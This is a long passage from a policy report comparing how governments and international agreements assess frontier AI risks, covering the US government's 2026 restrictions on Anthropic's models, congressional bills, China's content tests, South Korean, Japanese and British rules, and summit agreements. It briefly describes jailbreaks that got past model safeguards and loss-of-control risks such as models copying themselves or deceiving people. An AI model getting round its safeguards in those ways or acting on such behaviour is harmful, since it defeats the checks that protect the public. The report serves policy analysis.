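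There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A realistic test of hacking ability may include flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it would help attackers. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless. A hostile government might learn from a public threshold which attacks American defences are least able to withstand. The NSA is a sensible choice for this testing because few other agencies know as much about how real attacks work.

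None of this explains why the framework has to be secret too. The order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. The government could publish how long it keeps a model, who may use it and how a company can dispute a decision without revealing any test questions. It could also let a second body with security clearance, such as NIST's AI centre, repeat a sample of the NSA's tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues that the country should not accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on "institutional faith".

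### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the voluntary scheme began, the government imposed a mandatory restriction on Anthropic. A letter from the Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5, which it had released to the public, or the more capable Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

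The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the method essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen the method turn up a few minor flaws that were already known, and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, nearly all new releases by the leading developers would stop.

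Press reports described a more serious worry. Another American company had reportedly told officials about a jailbreak that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell which account was right. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down.

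The restrictions ended in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 starts to become available again |

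The US withdrew the export controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

### Whether the government had the power

The June order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters concerned particular foreign buyers, whereas the June order covered every foreign national.

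Mayer Brown reports that the letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets the department require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm raises three difficulties:

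- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. By law, "technology" is information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item.
- Most customers only send questions to a model over the internet and never receive a copy. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that such remote access to software was not an export. A bill now before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have that power.
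- The military intelligence rule is about particular countries, so it's an odd basis for restricting a Canadian accountant.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive annulled. The department withdrew the licence requirement less than three weeks after imposing it. A court is therefore less likely to rule on these questions, and the department could still apply the same legal theory to the next model.

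Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, as DW reported. This only partly weakens the suspicion, because Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

The episode also shows that the no-licensing clause in Executive Order 14409 gives developers little protection. Under the clause, section 3 does not authorise a licensing requirement, but this does not stop the Commerce Department from finding the authority in another law. The order also expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. Testing had not protected Anthropic either, even though the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

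Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had been working on a statute. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has the same date as Trump's June order. In July they and four other sponsors from both parties introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both texts borrow heavily from California's SB 53, including its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. They also borrow its definition of catastrophic risk as a single event with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, although the discussion draft omits the single-event wording.

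| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Assessment duty | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report risk assessments at release | The same, but the Commerce Department must set minimum requirements for frameworks |
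| Auditor | A licensed verifier checks compliance and judges whether the framework is adequate, twice a year | An independent auditor checks compliance every year; for the largest developers, a licensed verifier also judges adequacy at least every six months |
| Power to stop a release | No emergency power, but courts can order compliance | The Commerce Secretary can suspend development, release or internal use |
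| Effect on state law | Overrides laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Overrides new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date |
| Status | Never introduced in this form | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two committees |

The Senate has its own draft, which would impose a duty of care on developers and create a power to block models. The duty of care would revive the central idea of California's vetoed SB 1047. House members were still making further plans in November.

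The licensed verifiers would address the main weakness of SB 53, which is that a company can comply by keeping vague promises. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to say whether its framework was good enough. The verifier's review would also cover models that the company uses only internally. The company would choose and pay its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. But the government would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a remedy that the company ignored.

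The bill defines protection as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring enormous economic gains could therefore pass despite a considerable chance of disaster, and the risk may fall on people who don't share in those gains.

Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, praised the bill for covering only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models (the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). That focus spares small firms, but the Commerce Department could only raise the bill's compute threshold, not lower it. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so the bill is likely to cover fewer and fewer of the models that matter. The FRONTIER Act also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers.

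### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act's power to stop a model is the closest thing in the two House texts to the process that Anthropic asked for. If the Commerce Secretary made a preliminary determination that Heron posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the procedure would go as follows:

1. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
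2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The order has to describe the danger, the restrictions, and what would get them lifted.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then hand over the information behind the order, show that the evidence supports it, and decide within 30 days.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on fresh findings.
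5. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C.

Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

In June, by contrast, Anthropic received a letter without details and had no hearing. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model as an imminent catastrophic risk.

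But the bill would have helped less in June than it appears. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so they would have ended before an ordinary challenge could begin. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. The government could also avoid the procedure by giving a different reason. The June letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a court might well accept this as a separate ground.

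The high threshold for the finding itself might be a more important protection. If Anthropic's account is accurate, a jailbreak that revealed a few known, minor flaws would fall far short of posing an imminent risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

### The dispute over state laws

Both House texts would override, or "preempt", some state laws. Trump had already tried to limit state AI laws through Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. He could not cancel state statutes by executive order, so he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and asked for a proposal for a federal law.

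The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes three arguments against state regulation. The first is that different rules in each state make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. The second is that some states force "ideological bias" into models. The order cites Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which it says might make models produce false results. The third is that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders.

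The argument about start-ups is somewhat persuasive against a law like Colorado's, which covered small makers of hiring tools. It is weak against the frontier AI laws in California and New York, which are largely similar and place their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

The third argument is stronger. A company trains a model once and usually offers the same version throughout the country. If California requires a test before release, people in Texas get a model shaped by a legislature they did not elect. The June draft makes a related point when it calls model development a matter of national economic significance that needs uniform federal oversight.

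The case for the state laws rests largely on gaps in federal law. Since January 2025, no federal law has required developers to publish or follow a safety framework. If a court or Congress struck down the state laws now, only voluntary tests under a secret framework would remain. The states have also provided the material for a federal law, since the House texts copy SB 53. Many members of Congress have been unwilling to override the state laws without replacing them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

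Both House texts would provide such a replacement, but on different terms. In the June draft, the federal duties and the ban on state laws would both expire after three years, so the states would regain their powers unless Congress acted. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, but it would let state attorneys general receive the federal reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

The FRONTIER Act would probably displace SB 53's rules on published frameworks, release reports and incident reports. The bill bars states from enforcing such rules as well as from imposing "new" obligations. California might argue that the word "new" spares its existing rules, but the ban on enforcement would then have little effect. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably remain, because they fall outside the three subjects that the bill reserves for the federal government. California's lawsuit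 against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack would probably survive too, because it relies on public nuisance and deception laws that apply to every business.

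## Asian laws, British policy and international agreements

A developer that sells its models worldwide also faces quite different rules in Asia and Britain. China tests a chatbot's answers before the public can use it. South Korea imposes duties similar to the EU's but has promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. Japan and Britain rely mainly on companies' cooperation, as do most of the international agreements.

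### China's tests of generated content

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, almost a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not models that companies use only internally or that laboratories have not made available to the public.

Providers have extra duties if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. They must assess the service's security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The procedure has four steps:

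1. The provider tests the service or hires an outside assessor to do it.
2. It sends the regulator's provincial office a report on the assessment, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents, and officials can put questions to the model themselves. The application then goes to the national regulator.
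4. Once the national regulator accepts the filing, the provider can open the service to the public.

Filing works much like licensing because developers must wait for approval, which the EU Code does not require. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing process.

After launch, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or adjust the model, and tell the authorities. Regulators can demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms. They punish violations mostly under older laws on cybersecurity and data, and can suspend a service.

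The Measures do not specify how to test a model. The committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, TC260, filled this gap with a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. It then sets minimum sample sizes and pass marks:

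| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers across all 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | It refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |

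The third test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse every question that touches on politics. The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

No other government's rules define a pass this specifically, and two assessors using the same questions should get similar results. But the 90% pass mark applies to the whole sample. The bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on some risks, so a sample of 1,000 would include about 10 on each, and a model could fail all 10 on one such risk and still score 99%.

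The bigger limitation is that the 2024 document sets numerical tests for only some risks. It tells providers to pay attention to long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of models to make malicious software or biological weapons, but it sets no sample size or pass mark for any of these. If the developer of Heron, the imaginary coding model, wanted to offer it in China, the model could pass every numerical test without anyone measuring how much it helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers.

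The final standard adds detail on good practice, such as keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of the training data unless the developer has permission. CSET, the Georgetown centre that translated the standard as *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, doubts in a note that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new versions quickly.

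### China's framework on loss of control

TC260 covers the more extreme risks in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee published version 2.0 in September 2025, a year after the first. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as a roadmap for standards that shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control.

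Open models are a particularly important subject for China, because many of its leading developers let anyone download their models' parameters.

The framework describes a future in which AI systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with people for power. It adds a principle that combines trustworthy use with preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this change a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025). In a commentary on the internet regulator's website, Wang wrote that the framework should protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

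The new version also contains technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. These are only recommendations, so a developer does not have to test for loss of control by any date or show anyone the results, and it faces no penalty for skipping the tests.

China could require a test for loss of control fairly quickly. TC260's document on content became a national standard in little more than a year, and the regulator already relied on it when reviewing filings. If the committee wrote a test for loss of control, the regulator could add it to a procedure that companies already have to complete. The 2024 document had no such test. Even with one, the existing procedure would miss models that a company never offers to the public.

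### South Korea's two sets of duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the Act's duties into three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and broader governance. The assessment duties are in Article 32, which covers "high-performance" AI, and Articles 33 to 35, which cover "high-impact" AI. The government identifies high-performance AI partly by training compute and high-impact AI by its use. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system could fall into both classes.

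In South Korea, a company with a high-performance system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties are close to those in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, but South Korea has no equivalent of the long EU Code that explains how to meet them.

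High-impact AI includes systems for medical care, hiring and loan decisions. Suppose a bank plans to use an AI model to screen loan applications:

1. The bank checks whether the system is high-impact. If it isn't sure, it can ask the ministry.
2. It prepares a plan for managing risks and a plan for protecting users.
3. It works out how to explain the system's decisions, including the main criteria and an outline of the training data, as far as this is technically possible.
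4. It assigns people to oversee the system and keeps documents that show what it did.
5. It tries to assess the effects on people's basic rights before using the system.

The fifth step is weaker than the others because the Act only calls for companies to make an effort. But companies have an incentive to do the assessment, since public bodies are supposed to favour products whose makers have done it. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the Act's duties apply to both developers and companies that build products with AI.

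### South Korea's grace period

The largest fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, or about $20,400. Companies can be fined this much for failing to label AI-generated material, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that the ministry can also fine companies that fail to appoint a required local representative, refuse an inspection or disobey an order to correct a violation. A developer that did a poor risk assessment would therefore normally be ordered to correct it first, and fined only if it disobeyed. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is about 0.004% of that revenue.

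Even these fines are on hold. In the notice on its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year for fines. Yoo (2026) reported the day before the Act took effect that the grace period would also cover fact-finding investigations, and that the government was opening a support desk for businesses. The grace period can end no earlier than 22 January 2027.

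IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government used the decree to neutralise the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also renamed the committee that oversees the policy from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, which IAPP sees as a shift from oversight to economic growth.

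The article calls the grace period "multi-year", but the ministry has committed only to at least one year. The duties are already in force, even if nobody collects fines. The US government's market guide *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check that they comply before they launch a product. Delaying fines makes sense for a small company that has never written a risk management plan. It is harder to justify for developers of the largest models, which have the staff to do the work and in many cases already do it for the EU or California.

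### Japan's reliance on cooperation

Japan's AI Promotion Act became law in mid-2025 and took full effect that September. Most of its duties fall on the government, which must support research, write a national plan and run an AI headquarters under the prime minister. Companies must try to use AI well and to cooperate with government measures.

Under the Act, the government can study cases in which improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance or advice. The Act does not require companies to assess any particular risk at any particular time. If a gang used Heron against a Japanese hospital, officials could ask the developer how it happened and recommend better safeguards. They could not use the Act to fine the developer or make it withdraw the model, although criminal law and other existing laws would still apply.

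In 2024, two Japanese ministries published more detailed guidelines for businesses, which are also voluntary. Voluntary guidance has worked reasonably well in other policy areas, where large companies tend to follow it because they deal with the same ministries for years. It seems less likely to influence a foreign developer that has no staff in Japan and needs nothing from its government.

### British tests with the developers' permission

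Britain has no law on frontier models, but it has an unusually capable government body for testing them. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, often before release. It mainly examines whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, whether they can act without human control, and how strong their safeguards are.

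In an early example from 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got around the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods. Other models of the time had similar weaknesses, and Anthropic released the model. The institutes had no power to delay the release.

A parliamentary committee examined this arrangement in November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's work but points out that it is "not a regulator". Cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose incidents, or that anything will happen when the company and the institute disagree about safety. The committee lists ten gaps:

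- definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds
- legal power to get access to models
- independent verification of companies' safety claims
- controls on training, containment and internal use
- safety evidence before release
- compulsory incident reports
- a power to restrict or stop a model
- stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open models
- liability and compensation
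- protection for whistleblowers

There are arguments for keeping the system voluntary. Companies may show more to a laboratory that advises them than to an authority that can punish them, and the committee itself says that voluntary cooperation and the institute's access to talent need protection. Most of the best models also come from American and Chinese companies. Britain can set conditions on models sold there, but it has little control over how a company in California trains or uses them.

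These arguments are stronger against a heavy licensing system than against a simple right of access. A company that already lets AISI test its models would lose little if the law required it to, so the law would mainly affect companies that refuse.

### The bill that keeps moving

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning the election, it repeated the idea in July in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* pointed out that neither the speech nor its briefing notes explained what the rules would contain.

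The first version of the bill would have required companies to submit their models to AISI for evaluation. In 2025 ministers delayed it in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. The broader bill was not expected before the next King's Speech. That speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill, according to SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

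One of several likely causes of the delay is that people in Britain disagree about what the bill should do. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, writes that in October the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

Parliament's committees show the same split. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) focused on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. Its examples included prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason. The committee also complained that powerful developers can pass liability to the weaker organisations that use their systems. In the press release *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe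 human rights risks* (2026), it asked for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers.

Two months later, the business committee put much more weight on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A bill that only gave AISI access to frontier models would do almost nothing for the prisoners in the first report, while a bill about rights in automated decisions would not give AISI access to a laboratory that was keeping its strongest model to itself. One bill could do both, but it would be long and more groups would have a reason to oppose it.

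### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that people must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
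2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham's main evidence was a letter from AISI, which he had asked it to publish. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes the passages he read out. In them, the institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, but said it was "highly uncertain". According to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), the institute also found that current safety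 methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

So far the compact is only a set of principles. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these will matter more than the principles. The phrase "independent experts can check", for example, could refer to a state inspector with a right of entry or to a consultant whom the company pays and can dismiss. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the laboratories. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, pointed out at the hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. The four principles do not specify who decides what an evaluator may publish.

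Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants this agreement before it introduces a British bill. Since most developers are abroad, a common standard would achieve more than a British law could. But Britain could pursue both. It will be asking other governments to guarantee independent checks while its own institute can test a model only if the developer agrees. A short law on access would make that request more credible, and could take effect even if the G20 never reached an agreement.

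### From Bletchley to Seoul

In November 2023, Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a joint declaration. The United States and China both signed, which they have rarely done since for a text mainly about severe AI risks. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern.

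In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, but the declaration does not require anyone to assess a model. The governments kept the first commitment. Yoshua Bengio led an international scientific report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025, and several countries set up institutes like Britain's. Some governments and developers also agreed at the summit that public bodies should help test new models before release, which led to the voluntary tests at AISI.

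Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard (2023)). That claim was much too strong, since the declaration imposed no duties, but the institutes and the report have lasted longer than many summit promises.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, led to more specific commitments from companies. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China.

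Each company promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain what it would do if a model reached them, and stop developing or releasing a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework covering all this.

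By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published a framework around the time of that summit. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had not. xAI's framework was only a draft, which the company planned to finish within three months. It missed that date too and published the final version in August.

Companies that missed the deadline faced only criticism. Still, the 12 public frameworks were progress, because only a few companies had published anything similar before Seoul. The commitments also gave legislators a model. California's SB 53 turned much the same promise into a legal duty for large developers, and the EU's Code of Practice refers to similar frameworks.

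The political agreement behind the summits weakened in the meantime. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, which contained much less about severe risks than the Bletchley Declaration.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

In 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, the G7 countries produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, through their Hiroshima Process. The first of its 11 actions is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release. The code's examples of risks include weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, as well as bias, privacy violations and threats to democracy. Other texts keep these two groups of risks separate.

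At first nobody could tell whether a company was following the code, so in February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how they evaluate risks, secure their systems, deal with incidents and mark AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Japanese firms Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. Anyone can now read and compare their descriptions. But the questions are mostly open-ended and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true, so readers usually can't tell how good a company's tests were, as with California's published frameworks.

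### The Council of Europe convention and HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel, the EU and several smaller European countries signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in early 2025.

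A country must ratify the convention, not just sign it, to be bound by it. The convention takes effect three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Britain had still not ratified it in mid-November 2026.

Each country that joins the convention must make sure that AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are identified, assessed, prevented and reduced. The assessment must account for the severity and probability of the effects, continue throughout the system's life and, where appropriate, include testing before first use. The country must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

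These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, a country can apply the convention directly or deal with the risks in some other way. This choice helped get more countries to sign, but it also means two parties could treat the same developer very differently. The convention exempts national security activities and, in most cases, research on systems that are not yet in use. It has no fines, but countries report to each other on what they have done.

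To help with the assessments, the Council of Europe adopted a voluntary method called HUDERIA in November 2024. It has four main parts. A city council that wanted to use software to rank job applicants could apply them like this:

1. Context-based risk analysis. The council looks at the software, the hiring process and the local labour market, and decides whether the possible effects on rights are serious enough for a full assessment.
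2. Stakeholder engagement. It talks to the people whom the software could affect, such as disabled applicants and people with foreign degrees.
3. Risk and impact assessment. It considers how badly a wrongful rejection would hurt someone, how many people it could happen to, whether the council could undo the harm, and how likely it is.
4. Mitigation plan. It decides how to prevent or reduce the harm, and how people can complain and get a remedy.

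The council then repeats the process when the software or its use changes. Compared with the rights assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act, HUDERIA puts more emphasis on consulting the people affected, who may know about problems that an official would miss. But it is poorly suited to assessing Heron's hacking abilities. A cyberattack could harm almost anyone, so it isn't clear whom the developer should consult, and talking to them would not reveal what the model can do.

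### The Paris Call

The newest agreement is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which came from a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. It starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone.

More governments joined the Paris declaration within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, and is open to more signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from 10 November, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, leaving nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It also adds the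 word "verification" to the sentence calling for urgent results.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They also promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies' results much easier to compare than the answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire. Developers must be able to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use.

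Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation, but the text qualifies this twice, with "where appropriate" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The signatories will strictly comply with the safety standards of national authorities, but this requires little of them in Britain and Japan, which have no binding standards for frontier models. On incidents, they promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

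*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and notes that the declaration sets no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. It's too early to tell what the signatories will deliver, and this may remain hard to judge because the text sets no deadlines.

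### What each measure treats as the main danger

| Measure | Main danger | Who assesses, and when | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Prohibited content and public order | The provider before launch, then the regulator | No public service without a filing |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Many risks, including loss of control | Developers and users, at every stage | Nothing; it is advice |
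| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Severe harm from the largest models; rights and safety in sensitive uses | The company, throughout the system's life or before use | An order, then a small fine after the grace period |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Improper use that violates rights | The government, after problems appear | Guidance or advice |
| AISI's tests | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | AISI, often before release, if the developer agrees | The developer decides |
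| Seoul Commitments | Severe risks from frontier models | The company, before release | Public criticism |
| Hiroshima code | Severe risks, bias, privacy and democracy | The company, throughout the system's life | Published answers, if the company takes part |
| Council of Europe convention | Rights, democracy and the rule of law | Whoever national law makes responsible, at every stage | Reports to the other countries |
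| Paris Call | Misuse and loss of control | The company, with outside evaluators "where appropriate" | Nothing specified |

### Whether the measures are converging

A representative of China's national computer emergency centre, quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, said that Framework 2.0 follows global trends and deepens agreement on AI safety. An official is not a neutral judge of the government's own framework, but the documents partly support the claim. China's binding rules in 2023 were about content, but by 2025 a Chinese standards committee was writing about loss of control and the misuse of open models in terms similar to the EU Code's. South Korea, the EU and the Seoul signatories also want developers of the largest models to assess risks throughout a model's life.

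A more practical test of the claim is whether one assessment would satisfy several governments. Suppose Heron's developer has finished the work for the EU Code, including a study of how much the model helps beginners break into a hospital network. The developer could probably send most of this work to the Korean ministry with modest changes. It could use the same material to meet its Seoul commitments, answer parts of the Hiroshima questionnaire and prepare for tests at AISI.

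In China, the study would hardly help. The developer would need 2,000 questions about content, a keyword list and a check of its training data, and the authorities could refuse to let it open the service. A Chinese company's test results from an accepted filing would hardly help it in Europe either, because they would provide very little information about cyberattacks or loss of control. Neither company would have done much of the work for an assessment under HUDERIA, which depends on where and on whom the model is used.

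Kyrychenko and colleagues compared more than 40 regulatory documents from the EU, the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, and found that some controls overlap while others are specific to one jurisdiction. They also warn that enforcement is fragmented, so a single decision by an AI system can violate several laws and lead to several penalties. Companies face this problem even where the laws use similar vocabulary, because each authority applies its own rule.

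The measures are therefore converging mostly in how they describe severe risks and what they recommend to developers. Their binding duties still differ much more. Government support has not grown steadily either. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but neither signed the more detailed Paris Call three years later. South Korea may soon provide better evidence on convergence, because from January 2027 its ministry could enforce duties that closely resemble the EU's.

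## Who decides how much risk is acceptable, and who checks

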